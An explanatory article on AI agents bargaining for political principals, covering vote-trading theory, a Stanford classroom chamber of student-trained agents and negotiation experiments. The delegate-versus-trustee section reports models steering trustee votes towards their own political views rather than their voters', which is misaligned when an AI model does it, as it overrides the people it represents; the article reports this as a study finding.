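# Can AI agents bargain in politics? Multi-issue trade-offs, coalitions and legislative compromise

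## What an agent must do to bargain for someone in politics

In political bargaining, people who want different things and who each control part of the decision settle several disputed questions together. Legislators exchange support on bills, parties write a joint programme before they enter government, and committees amend a text until enough members will vote for it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read proposals and write arguments, and researchers have begun to use them as negotiators to see what agreements they reach.

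A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of actions, such as messages, offers and votes, to pursue a goal that someone has given it. The person or group it acts for is its principal. Often the only link between them is a prompt, a text that a designer writes and the model receives before anything else. The prompt states whom the agent represents, what they want and which moves the rules allow. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class in which each student's recorded answers went into the prompt word for word, and the agent had no other information about the student.

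### Why a list of positions is not enough

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Delegates to Trustees* that much of the research on AI representatives grades them on how well they reproduce what people have already said. That is a sensible test for an agent that casts one vote on one bill, but a poor one for an agent that has to make deals. Under majority rule a legislator has one vote per bill, so the vote cannot show how much the legislator cares, as Guerrero and Matter (2016) explain in *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*. Someone who would give up almost anything for a new clinic and someone who mildly likes the idea each count as one yes. Legislators express the difference by trading, and an agent can only do that for them if it has their priorities as well as their positions. After watching their students' agents, the Stanford instructors also concluded that an agent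 needs to know what its principal would fight for, what they would trade away and what they would refuse to accept.

In a council of three legislators, A, B and C, two votes pass a bill. Bill X builds a clinic in A's district, and bill Y builds a bridge in B's. Everyone pays for both. The numbers show how much each legislator values each outcome.

| Outcome | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
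| Neither bill passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only X passes | 5 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Only Y passes | −2 | 5 | −2 | 1 |
| Both pass | 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 |

A package is a proposed deal that settles several issues at once, with one option chosen for each. Two yes-or-no bills make four packages, the four rows of the table. Ten make 1,024, too many for a principal to rank in advance, so the agent has to work out their value from a handful of priorities. The simplest way is to add up the values of the parts, as the table does, and most of the theory of vote trading assumes that this works. But the value of one part can depend on another. If the bridge leads to the clinic, A may want the two together far more than the sum suggests.

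A party's fallback is what it gets if there is no agreement, here 0 for everyone. The fallback normally sets the party's threshold, the lowest score at which it should accept a package. Negotiation scholars call the fallback a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Sebenius's *BATNAs in negotiation* states that both sides can accept a deal only if each prefers it to its own BATNA. Suppose a regional fund would build A a smaller clinic, worth 4 to her, whenever the council does nothing. Her threshold rises to 4, and passing both bills, still worth 3 to her, becomes a bad deal. An agent whose prompt omits the fund will still accept that deal. When a negotiation covers several issues, the threshold can be a set of minimum terms instead of a single number, according to guidance on the *reservation price* from Harvard's Program on Negotiation.

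A mutual gain is a deal that leaves every party better off than the fallback. Passing both bills is not a mutual gain, because C loses 4. A third bill, Z, would build a school in C's district and is worth 5 to C and −2 to each of the others. If all three bills pass, everyone scores 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, so the package is a mutual gain.

Majority rule does not require a deal that benefits everybody, though. A winning coalition is a group with enough votes to pass a proposal, and it is minimal if losing any member would leave it without enough votes. A and B form a minimal winning coalition. They score 3 each if they pass X and Y alone, and only 1 each if they include C's school, so they have a reason to avoid a deal that benefits everybody even though one is available.

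An agent should also check whether a vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes whether a proposal passes, before making a concession to win it. If only A supports X, X fails, and a yes from B would make it pass. Once A and B both support X, C's vote doesn't change the result, so an agent that makes a concession to get it wastes the concession.

The agenda setter decides which proposal goes to a vote. If A sets the agenda, she can pair X with Y or X with Z and score 3 either way, so her choice determines whether B or C gets −4. The Baron-Ferejohn model, a standard formal account of bargaining in legislatures, starts from this advantage of the proposer.

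### Who pays for a successful trade

In logrolling, each side gives way on an issue it cares less about in return for support on one it cares more about. When the sides exchange votes, this is called vote trading. In the example, X and Y each fail by two votes to one if the council votes on them separately. If A votes for Y and B votes for X, both pass. A and B each gain 3 and C loses 4, for a net gain of 2.

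Now suppose C loses 4 points from each bill instead of 2. A and B's scores do not change, so they make the same trade and both bills pass again. C loses 8 points in total. The council's combined score is now −2, so it would have done better to pass nothing. A and B cannot see this from their own scores, and an experimenter who counts only the bills passed or the points A and B earn would miss it too.

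Economists were once more hopeful about this. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated logrolling as central to democratic politics, as the way voters with different priorities get round the crudeness of majority rule. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, answered that a trade benefits the traders but may harm everyone outside it. Their best-known example, which Casella and Macé (2020) set out in full in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, has three legislators and six bills. Without trading, all six bills pass and each legislator scores 2. Two of them then trade votes to defeat two bills, each strongly disliked by one of the traders. Both traders gain 2, and the third legislator, who liked both bills, loses 6. The other two pairs do the same, so all six bills fail and everybody scores 0, each having gained 2 twice and lost 6 once.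 The sum in the council example assumes that a point for A equals a point for C, which a critic could reject. This example doesn't need that assumption, because all three legislators end up worse off by their own scores.

Larger deals can repair some of this. In the six-bill example, all three legislators could agree to undo their trades together. Casella and Macé report a proof by Casella and Thomas Palfrey that when groups of any size may trade, there is always some sequence of trades that ends at a point no group wants to leave, and that the outcome there is Pareto optimal, meaning nobody could do better without somebody doing worse. But some sequences of trades never settle, and a Pareto optimal outcome can still be harmful. The council's harmful trade is Pareto optimal because A and B would lose their 3 points if it were undone.

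Most of these models give legislators full knowledge of one another's preferences. Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, takes the knowledge away. A voter in his model who gives up a vote on issue 2 for an extra vote on issue 1 expects to gain

2|u₁| × p₁ − 2|u₂| × p₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the strengths of her feeling on the two issues. The probability p₁ is the chance that her partner disagrees with her on issue 1 and holds the deciding vote there; p₂ is the chance that they disagree on issue 2 and that her own vote would have decided it. (The 2 appears because Jones scores a defeat as negative, so a reversal counts double.) He then asked how often such trades help the whole committee. With preferences drawn from American survey answers on economic inequality and government regulation, about 38.5% of trades had a positive expected effect on the group's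 total. The share depends heavily on who is in the room. It was about 95% in an invented committee where one side cared intensely and the other hardly at all, and zero in one where most members felt strongly. The survey figure comes from one pair of issues and one-for-one swaps, so it is an illustration of the risk more than an estimate for real legislatures.

An agenda setter can produce the same harm without any trading. Casella and Macé describe a case from Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia with three voters and three issues, where each issue is worth 3 to a different voter and −2 to the other two. Each issue fails alone, and a bundle of all three fails because everyone would lose 1. But an agenda setter who wants all three to pass can cut every issue in half and offer three bills, each combining half of one issue with half of another. Each bill passes by a regular majority of two to one. Together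 they enact all three issues, and every voter loses 1.

The more hopeful results come from models in which the winners can compensate the losers. *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (Lazrak and Zhang, 2025) studies a committee whose members make promises that take effect only if the vote goes a certain way. It shows that if a reform raises total welfare, there are stable sets of promises under which it passes. In the milder version of the council example, A and B could each give C something worth 2.5, leaving A and B with 0.5 each and C with 1. In the harsher version, no transfer can leave all three better off, and C would gain by offering A 4 points to walk away. The paper's result depends on strong conditions: everyone must know everyone's preferences, promises must be enforceable, and nobody may take back a promise without the recipient's consent.

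Vote trades are hard to enforce because both sides have a motive to cheat. Once B has voted for the clinic, A would score 5 instead of 3 by voting against the bridge. Buchanan and Tullock, in the chapter *Simple Majority Voting*, thought trading unlikely in a referendum partly because a secret ballot hides whether anyone kept their word. Human legislators still face this problem, but they vote in the open and meet again, so they can return favours and remember betrayals. Experimenters with software agents can remove it by writing the promise into the code, as the Stanford class did.

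Casella and Macé conclude from the theory that the benefits of trading votes for other votes, or selling them for money, do not survive modest changes in assumptions. They see more promise in rules that let each voter move their own votes from one issue to another without a partner. Tests of bargaining agents are therefore more informative if they measure how much a deal benefits each principal and how much it harms people who were not party to it, rather than only whether the agents reached a deal.

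### Four failures behind one vote

Trades are also hard for outsiders to recognise. Legislators hide them, since voting against their own declared position looks disloyal. Guerrero and Matter therefore inferred trading in the US Congress from more than 9 million votes over 40 years. They estimated each legislator's position from lopsided votes, where there is little reason to trade. Then they searched close votes for an unexpected yes that helped a bill's sponsor, and checked whether the sponsor had done the same in return. They found more trading in the Senate than in the House and a decline in recent congresses, but concede that the method cannot confirm any single trade.

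Anyone who audits an agent faces the same problem. Suppose A's agent votes for the bridge, the bridge passes, and the clinic fails, leaving A with −2. She cannot work out why from the roll call alone, and there are at least four quite different explanations.

The agent may have accepted B's help on a trivial bill as a fair trade because its prompt recorded that A favours X and opposes Y, but not how much she cares about each. Such an agent would misjudge trades from the start, even if nobody pressured it. Asking it to rank a few packages before the talks begin, and showing A the ranking, would expose the problem.

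The agent may instead have had the right priorities but bargained badly. For example, it may have voted for Y before securing B's vote on X, made concessions to win a vote that was never in doubt, or settled for a package worth 1 when a package worth 3 could have passed. Experimenters can isolate bad bargaining by giving agents an exact table of scores, because a poor result then cannot come from not knowing what the principal wants.

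An agent capitulates when it gives up its principal's position under social pressure without getting anything adequate in return. For example, B's agent repeats that A is the only obstacle and that the whole chamber is waiting, and A's agent gives way without receiving a better offer or any new facts. Evaluators can detect capitulation by keeping the offer fixed and varying how hard the other agent pushes.

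Drift is an agent's growing departure from its original instructions as an interaction goes on, and it can happen without an adversary. After sixty messages about financing the bridge, an agent's proposals may focus only on getting some budget passed and leave out the clinic. Evaluators can test for drift by giving the agent the same choice early and late in the interaction, under the same pressure.

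These failures need different remedies. A longer interview with A would fix missing priorities but would not help an agent that cannot count votes. A coded rule that blocks any package below A's threshold would stop some capitulations, but it would be useless if the threshold were wrong. One failure can also contribute to another. One Stanford student, whose agent changed its position on the proposal she cared about most, suspected that she had not made clear enough to it how strongly she held her view.

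### Delegate or trustee

A's agent may have changed its vote because B's agent made a good argument, showing that the bridge would cut ambulance times in A's own district. That may not be a failure, and whether A should be pleased depends on what she thinks a representative should do.

Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who follows the constituents' stated wishes, from a trustee, who uses his or her own judgement. In the classic defence of the trustee, the 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Edmund Burke told voters that their wishes ought to weigh heavily with him, but he refused to take binding instructions. A representative owes constituents his judgement, he argued, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion." He also objected that instructions fix the decision before the discussion and come from people who have not heard the arguments. This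 objection applies with some force to bargaining, where the people giving instructions have not seen the offers either. A strict delegate has no instruction for a package that nobody had thought of when the principal wrote the prompt.

Burke would still have disliked bargaining agents, because he denied that Parliament was a meeting of ambassadors from rival interests and said that members should seek the good of the whole nation. In the harsher version of the council example, a delegate for A takes the trade because A gains 3, but Burke's trustee would also count C's loss of 8 and refuse. A trustee devoted only to A's long-term interest might well accept. A designer therefore has to decide whose good the agent serves as well as whose judgement it follows, and calling the agent a "trustee" settles only whose judgement it follows. *Political Representation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of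 Philosophy, describes the demands on delegates and trustees as contradictory and reports the philosopher Hanna Pitkin's view that theorists should not try to reconcile them.

Fulay and colleagues tested language models as delegates and as trustees, using biographies of one hundred invented Americans written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. As a delegate, a model predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well the person would fare after a yes and after a no. In one version, it scored six successive five-year periods, and the researchers added up the scores with a discount on later periods, using the formula u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅. With α near 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. The option with the higher total got the vote. The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, with no voter in the prompt.

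On contested policies, the trustee votes moved towards the model's own view. GPT-4o's votes matched its own view 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee with a long horizon. For Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, the figure rose from 57% to 72%. Across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On subjects where experts broadly agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, the trustee votes moved towards the experts' view, and support for limiting emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

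The researchers interpret this as a trade-off between better-informed votes and more bias, but the evidence for the benefit is weaker than the evidence for the bias. On every policy with an expert consensus, the models' own view agreed with the experts, so the experiment cannot distinguish a shift towards expertise from a shift towards the model's opinion. The voters were also invented, so nobody could ask them which vote had served them better.

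If many agents in a chamber run on the same model and have the freedom of trustees, this bias may lead them to agree because they share a default opinion, which from outside would look very much like compromise. This would affect some constituents more than others, since the gap between delegate and trustee votes in this experiment was widest for Republican and lower-income profiles.

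## A classroom legislature of personal agents

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford's Graduate School of Business, teaches a course in which thirty undergraduates build agents to represent them. In 2026 he ran a two-part experiment in the course with Piper Fleming, who built the software, and Madeleine Mayhew, the course assistant. Students first trained agents to vote as they themselves would. A week later the agents entered a shared chamber where they could buy and sell votes.

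The three describe both parts in *Training AI to Govern for Us*, a newsletter article rather than a research paper. Hall's lab publishes new research every week. Gilson (2026), in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, quotes him as saying that AI helps such fast work meet "some minimal standards of rigor", and that slower, closely evaluated research is still necessary. The numbers below are best read as results of this fast work.

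### Teaching an agent to vote like its owner

Before class, the students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, which are motions that investors put to a vote at a company's annual meeting. The instructors did not tell them that these votes would later be used to score their agents. In class, each student talked to Claude about how they vote and why. Each student's answers went into the prompt of an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. When the agents voted on the same ten proposals, they matched their students 62% of the time on average, and two matched on all ten.

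The two students with perfect agents had trained them differently. One began with a paragraph on the issues she cared about most, including labour, gender and inequality, and then answered questions one at a time. After about twenty, she noticed that Claude kept returning to subjects her paragraph had covered, so she told it to ask ten quick questions that would be hard for her and controversial given what she had already said. Claude then moved on to gun control and healthcare. The other answered only a handful of questions before asking Claude to interview him about his broader values and push back on whatever he said. Claude occasionally summarised his views, and he corrected or confirmed the summaries.

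Both methods make sense. An agent learns more by asking about what it finds hard to predict than by asking questions whose answers it can already guess. An argument can also help it distinguish firm convictions from passing opinions, which it must do to bargain well.

Other students had ideas that look just as sensible. One answered only five questions, but for each he set out a general rule, the evidence to consult and the exceptions. Another asked Claude what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on questions he had not answered. The reply revealed a preference for transparency over restrictions that he recognised but had never stated. A third had Claude read the newsletters she followed and write a "constitution" of her values from them. None of these three agents scored ten, but their exact scores are not reported. Ten votes are also a coarse measure. If an agent's true accuracy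 is 62%, luck alone will typically move its score by about a vote and a half in either direction.

### How good is 62%?

Hall, Fleming and Mayhew put the odds of getting two perfect scores from coin-flipping agents at something like 1 in 4,600. A coin gets all ten votes right with probability p = 1/1,024. Among n coin-flipping agents, the chance that at least two do so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

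With 30 agents this comes to about 1 in 2,450. The published figure fits 22 agents, so perhaps some students were absent or had not finished.

Either number is small enough to rule out coin-flipping, but that is a weak test because nobody expected the agents to choose at random. If every agent instead had the same 62% chance of matching its student on each proposal, at least two perfect scores would occur in about one in 40 classes of thirty, or one in 70 classes of 22. That is still unusual, so the result is weak evidence that some agents were better than others. It doesn't show that the training made them better, because a student whose opinions are conventional or close to the model's default answers is easier to match however she conducts the interview.

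Fifty per cent is also a weak baseline for the average match rate. If the class had split 70 to 30 on every proposal, an agent that knew nothing about its student and always voted with the class majority would match 70% of the time on average, better than the real agents did. If the students' votes on different proposals were independent, a class of thirty such agents would also have about a one-in-five chance of producing at least two perfect scores. The authors do not report the splits, but they later picked out the three most divisive proposals, so the other seven must have been more lopsided.

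The agents also all ran on the same model, and Fulay and colleagues' trustee experiment showed that models have political leanings. If Haiku tends to favour proposals for more corporate disclosure, and Stanford undergraduates do too, the agents would score above 50% even with an empty preference file. Running them with an empty file would show by how much. A stricter test would give each agent another student's file. If the average stayed near 62%, the interviews would have given the agents no useful information about individual students.

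The agents may not have been able to reach 100%, either. The authors admit that they were not sure what they thought on many issues, and that it sometimes felt as if Claude was doing the thinking for them. A student who voted on the same ten proposals twice, a week apart, might well contradict herself once or twice. If, for example, students agree with their own earlier votes only 80% of the time, then 62% is closer to the practical limit than it looks. Asking the students to vote again would have been an easy way to measure their consistency.

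### Inside the chamber

For the second part, the instructors gave each agent 100 tokens and put the three most divisive proposals before the chamber. An agent could vote, post a public statement, offer another agent tokens for its vote, or accept such an offer. The system polled the agents every three seconds. On each turn, an agent's prompt contained the full history, the current tally, the offers it had received, other agents' active deals and its remaining tokens. Students could watch the public chamber on one screen and their agent's private reasoning on another, but they could not edit, redirect or veto the agent's actions.

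Once an agent accepted a deal, the code set its vote to match, regardless of what the model wrote later, so no agent could break a deal. The tokens removed a second obstacle to trade. In the council of A, B and C, A could trade with B only because each wanted the other's vote. With tokens, an agent can sell its vote to one agent and use the proceeds to buy a vote from another.

One agent did roughly this when it took a large sum for its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent tokens on the two he cared about more. The student finished top of the class's token leaderboard and said this trade was the part of the run closest to what he wanted. The agent was not explicitly trained to trade across issues by importance, and the paper acknowledges that the trade may have been a fluke. Rerunning the chamber with the student's priorities reversed would be a fair check, because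 an agent that had understood them should then sell a different vote. The paper also does not report whether the agent's spending changed the result on either of the two proposals he cared about more.

Another agent voted against all of its student's preferences, made no deals and left no clear reasons. The student watched on her screen and could not work out what had gone wrong. The paper compares the experience to handing your proxy to a stranger and walking away. But such a case is unsurprising given the first stage, because an agent that matches its student 62% of the time will get three proposals in a row wrong with probability 0.38³, or about 5%. Among thirty agents, ordinary error should produce one or two such cases, and more if divisive proposals are harder to predict.

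The student mentioned earlier, whose agent changed its vote on the proposal she cared about most, found no clear justification either. She suspected that the agent gave way to social pressure, which would make the change a capitulation. The chamber's code may instead have changed the vote, because it overrode the vote of any agent that had accepted a deal. An agent could therefore argue for a yes in its reasoning while the chamber recorded a no. The list of accepted deals would show whether that happened here.

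In all of these cases, mistakes about what the student wanted are mixed up with mistakes in bargaining. At 62% accuracy per proposal, an agent has the right position on all three only about 24% of the time. Many of the agents were probably bargaining for the wrong position on at least one proposal, and some bargaining that looked bad may have been competent but aimed at positions the student didn't hold.

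### Which votes are worth buying

The authors were most struck by how the agents spent their tokens. Many paid agents that were already voting their way. The authors note that clean models of which legislator to pay exist, and that the agents were not obviously following any.

A simple calculation supports this criticism. In a chamber of nine, a proposal needs five votes to pass. Suppose four agents intend to vote yes and five intend to vote no, and the opponents would switch for 10, 25, 40, 60 and 80 tokens. A supporter with 100 tokens should pay only the cheapest opponent, whose pivotal vote turns a 4–5 defeat into a 5–4 win. Giving those 10 tokens to an existing supporter would leave the count at 4–5, and buying a second opponent's vote would cost another 25 without changing the outcome. If the proposal were three votes short, the cheapest win would cost 10 + 25 + 40 = 75 tokens, and the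 buyer would have to decide whether winning was worth that much. The Stanford agents did not know one another's prices, but they could all see the tally.

This assumes that nobody else is buying votes. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) studies two vote buyers who move in turn, where the losing buyer always gets a last chance to attack the winner's coalition. In that setting, buying more votes than the proposal needs can be cheaper than buying just enough.

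To see why, suppose that the nine members have no opinion about the proposal, and that defeating it is worth 60 tokens to a rival. The rival can win over any unpaid member for almost nothing. If the first buyer pays only five members, the rival needs to win over one of them to defeat the proposal, so the first buyer must pay each of the five 60 tokens to prevent this. If the first buyer pays six, the rival needs to win over two of them, and 30 tokens each is enough.

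| Members the first buyer pays | Paid members the rival must win over | Payment to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 60 | 300 |
| 6 | 2 | 30 | 180 |
| 7 | 3 | 20 | 140 |
| 8 | 4 | 15 | 120 |
| 9 | 5 | 12 | 108 |

The minimal winning coalition is the most expensive one to defend. The larger coalition should include members who already like the proposal, because they cost less to hold. If the buyer wants a rival to have to pay 12 tokens to make a member switch sides, and a mild supporter would already demand 5, the buyer only has to add 7. A payment that seems unnecessary given the current vote count can therefore protect the coalition against later defections.

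Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, worked out the theory for a finite number of voters, the version that fits a classroom. He gave a counterexample to a condition that Groseclose and Snyder had called necessary for a minimal coalition. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted the counterexample and repaired their proposition by assuming that the winning buyer leaves some member of her coalition unpaid. The arithmetic in the table does not rely on the faulty condition.

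Buying extra votes can make sense even without a rival buyer. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2023) models a single buyer and a committee whose members would each suffer if the proposal passed, by an amount only that member knows. When members vote simultaneously, the cheapest set of bribes that guarantees a win covers at least 50% more members than the number of votes required. In the chamber of nine, where five votes win, that means bribing at least eight members. The result gives no reason to pay a committed supporter, however, because every member in the model would rather the proposal failed.

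The insurance argument gives a reason to buy votes from agents that already lean towards yes, and the Stanford rules strengthen it. In Groseclose and Snyder's model, a rival can still outbid the first buyer for any member. In the classroom, code fixed an agent's vote once it accepted a deal, so a single token could permanently stop a rival from buying a friendly vote. An agent that already intends to vote yes has little reason to refuse a token for promising to do so. If five of the nine agents lean towards yes, the cheapest way to secure the proposal is to sign up those five at one token each. To an observer, this would look exactly like bribing agents that are already on side. Buying friendly votes stops making sense once a majority is locked in, or if the opponents have nothing left to spend.

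So the payments alone cannot show whether the agents were confused, but the chamber's logs could. For each payment, an analyst would need to know:

- the tally at that moment and how many votes were already locked
- how the recipient had voted and what it had posted until then
- whether a rival had made the recipient an offer
- what the paying agent wrote in its private reasoning

An agent that pays for votes as insurance should start with the allies most likely to defect, pay more once rivals begin making offers, and stop when it has a majority. An agent that misunderstands majority rule would show none of these patterns, and might even pay agents who had already committed their votes in another deal.

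The authors have not published such a breakdown. They suggest three possible explanations: poor strategic reasoning under pressure, a weak grasp of majority voting, or a deeper problem that language models have in adversarial groups. Several students noticed during the run that the payments did not seem to follow a coherent plan. This makes confusion a more likely explanation than insurance, though the students formed that impression while text was scrolling past. A cleaner experiment would let only one side buy votes. Insurance would then serve no purpose, so continued payments to allies would be strong evidence of confusion.

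### One run, with tokens that bought nothing

Hall and his colleagues ran the chamber only once, and they say they do not know which of their design choices mattered most. Those choices include the number of proposals, the size of the token pool, the polling interval, the contents of the prompt and the enforcement of deals in code. They suggest that twenty more runs, with these settings deliberately varied, would begin to show which ones matter most.

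The choice of model belongs on that list too. Fortune (2026) reported on 15-day simulations in which groups of agents lived together and voted. Agents running on Claude rarely dissented, those running on Gemini or Grok agreed on about 55–85% of issues, and a population of mixed models disagreed most. The Stanford agents had different students' views in their prompts, which should have produced more conflict, but thirty agents running on the same Claude model may still agree unusually often.

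The paper also concedes that made-up tokens give the agents nothing real to care about. A worse problem is that the tokens had no use after the third vote. An agent that cares only about the results should therefore refuse to sell a vote that might matter on the last proposal. Tokens then have no use after the second vote either, so the agent should also refuse to sell there, and the same reasoning applies to the first. If every agent reasoned this way, no votes would be sold. The agent that sold a cheap vote to pay for more important ones could only succeed because others accepted tokens they had no good use for. Another agent sold its vote on every proposal, giving up all of its student's influence for worthless tokens. Experiments with real goods, such as Anthropic's Project Deal, do not have this flaw.

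The instructors already had every student's own vote on the three proposals, so they could easily have compared those votes with the chamber's results. The comparison would show whether the agents had passed what their principals wanted and whether the payments had changed anything. The article reports neither the students' tallies nor the chamber's results.

The principals were also unusual because they were Hall's students, who, he noted in a reply to readers of the lab's newsletter, Free Systems, were obviously inclined to find this work useful and interesting. He wants to try it with the general public to learn whether ordinary people would sit through the training and repeat it as their views change.

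No rerun of the chamber seems to have been published by October 2026. Free Systems' *An army of citizens building evals* describes a later session in which the students built their own tests of language models, on subjects from the Brazilian election to altered logic puzzles. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes the nearest thing to a larger trial, four weeks in which 239 agents helped to run a temporary community. The agents allocated a shared treasury on behalf of their principals, funding projects that ranged from filament for 3D printers to a trauma-imaging study. They also worked on a "living constitution" in a forum with 469 public posts. These figures show that people will let agents spend a common fund, but not whether the residents would have spent it the same way.

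Hall had seen agents write a constitution in an earlier project, which he describes in *Training AI to Govern for Us*. He gave a group of Claude agents different goals and personalities and a fixed pool of tokens to divide in each session. He set the goals so that the agents' total demands exceeded the pool and some of them had to compromise. The agents could propose policies, debate, amend and vote, and Hall encouraged them to design their own constitution.

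After twelve sessions, the constitution had grown from under 200 words to almost 10,000. The agents were spending nearly all their plenary time on procedural amendments rather than policy. Their prose had become so dense that they raised concerns themselves about loopholes they could no longer track.

Hall had asked for a constitution and describes no comparison group without one, so the agents' focus on procedure may not have been drift. Scarcity may also have contributed. When agents divide a fixed pool of tokens, one agent's gain is another's loss, but a new rule about the order of debate takes tokens from nobody, so it may have been the easiest thing to agree on. Hall could test this explanation by running the same agents with enough tokens for everyone, to see whether they spend less time on procedure.

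## Trading concessions across several issues

The Stanford results reflected both misunderstandings of the students and bad bargaining. Tests that give each agent an exact table of scores avoid mixing the two. They also let researchers calculate the best available deal and compare it with the one the agents reached.

Deal or No Deal is a small game of this kind. Two agents divide a set of books, hats and balls, such as three books, one hat and two balls. Each agent sees only what the items are worth to itself, and both score nothing if they fail to agree.

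| | Each book | The hat | Each ball | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first agent | 2 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Value to the second agent | 0 | 6 | 2 | 10 |

The three books together are worth 6 to the first agent and nothing to the second, while the hat is worth 6 to the second and nothing to the first. If the first agent takes the books, the second takes the hat and each takes a ball, both score 8. If the first takes the hat and the second takes the books instead, both score 2. The better deal is logrolling, because each agent gives up something worth nothing to it for something it values.

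The balls are worth the same to both agents, so giving both balls to one agent changes the scores from 8–8 to 10–6 or 6–10 but leaves the sum at 16. Trading books for the hat creates joint value, while dividing the balls only decides each principal's share of it. An agent can be good at creating joint value and bad at winning a share of it, or the reverse, and most of the disagreement in this research comes from studies that measure different skills of the two.

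### What training changed

In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) ran this scenario with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Before training, the agents told each other their priorities within three messages, and the first agent offered the right exchange, giving up the hat for the books and balls. The second agent replied with a muddled proposal. Read literally, it kept the three books, which were worthless to the second agent, and gave away the hat and both balls, so the first agent would score 4 and the second 0. The agents then repeated their calculations until the conversation ended, without managing to write the exchange as a correct proposal.

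The researchers then trained the first agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In bargaining the score arrives only at the end, so a useful early question gets no immediate score. The researchers therefore collected 400 conversations and trained a second model to predict the final score from the conversation so far and a possible next message. They then trained the agent to favour messages with high predicted scores, and repeated the cycle four times. The opponent was an untrained copy of the same model throughout.

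After training, the second agent said that it wanted the hat and at least one ball. The first agent immediately offered the hat and one ball, keeping the books and the other ball. They agreed in four messages, and each scored 8 points.

Across 300 pairs of conversations from before and after training, the share that included trades between item types rose from 72.3% to 80.3%. The trained agent more often used what its partner had told it (91.3% of conversations, up from 82.7%) and less often revealed its own item values (57.0%, down from 71.3%). Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the transcripts, so these percentages depend on its judgment. The untrained model already traded across items in most conversations, so training made an existing behavior more common.

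The agent's average score on 100 new scenarios rose from 0.52 to 0.70. The score for a completed deal was

(own points ÷ 5) × 0.9ᵗ⁻¹,

where t is the number of turns, and a failed negotiation scored 0. The improvement therefore mixes more frequent agreements, quicker ones and better terms. A comparison agent that received credit only for the immediate effect of each message reached 0.58, which suggests that crediting early moves for later results did help.

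The formula counts only the trained agent's points, so the score would be the same whether the partner got 2 points or 8. The 0.70 is therefore evidence of a better result for the trained agent, but not necessarily of more joint value.

Jiang and colleagues also trained agents on a negotiation that looks more political. Two stakeholders, each with a private threshold, had to agree on a project's infrastructure, environmental protection, employment, funding and compensation. The trained agent's score rose from 0.48 to 0.65. But the program that generated the scenarios gave both sides their highest score for the first option on every issue. Choosing all five first options was therefore the best deal for both, although the prompts told each agent to expect opposition. This result is not evidence of logrolling, because an agent could improve by learning that both sides had the same first choices.

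### Where knowledge of the other side is lost

The trained agent did well partly because it used its partner's stated priorities. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent benefits from knowing those priorities from the start. The agents in this study negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date, car model and warranty. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the same family, played both buyer and seller.

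Each side's score was a weighted sum of the terms, rescaled to run from 0 for its worst permitted contract to 1 for its ideal one. In some trials, an agent's prompt also listed the other side's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. Each condition had 100 trials.

| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Sum | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
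| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less than twice its standard error, so it might be due to chance, but there is no sign that the seller benefited from the information.

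The agents had picked up the information. Each agent wrote out its reasoning before each message, and the researchers used a language model to extract from that reasoning what the agent thought the other side wanted. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers scored above 0.7 for accuracy about the seller's five most important terms. Sellers were slower, but even agents without a list did better than chance.

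The agents also acted on these beliefs. Sellers tended to offer what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. Since the same model played both parts, its role alone was enough to make it generous or tough.

The breakdown came when an agent revised its offer. For each revision, Cosentino and colleagues calculated

c = Σ max(0, d × Δ) and g = (1/K) Σ sign(θ) × Δ.

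Here Δ is the change in a term since the agent's previous offer. In the first formula, d is +1 or −1, depending on which direction the agent thinks the other side prefers, so c measures how far the agent has moved towards the other side. In the second, θ is the agent's own weight on a term, and g averages the changes in its K most important terms, counting improvements as positive.

Suppose the buyer badly wants an extended warranty and the seller cares most about price. If the seller adds the warranty and raises the price in the same offer, c and g are both positive. If it adds the warranty and leaves its main terms unchanged, c is positive and g is zero. In the experiment, g was typically near zero or negative when an agent made a concession. When only one side had a list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

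The calculation compares only an agent's own successive offers, so g does not record a trade in which the seller adds the warranty and the buyer responds with a higher price. But the final contracts suggest that such trades were rare. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63–91% of cases. The final price differed by less than $1,000 on average between deals where the seller conceded the model or interior and deals where the buyer did. The first price proposed predicted the final price much better than either side's weight on price did.

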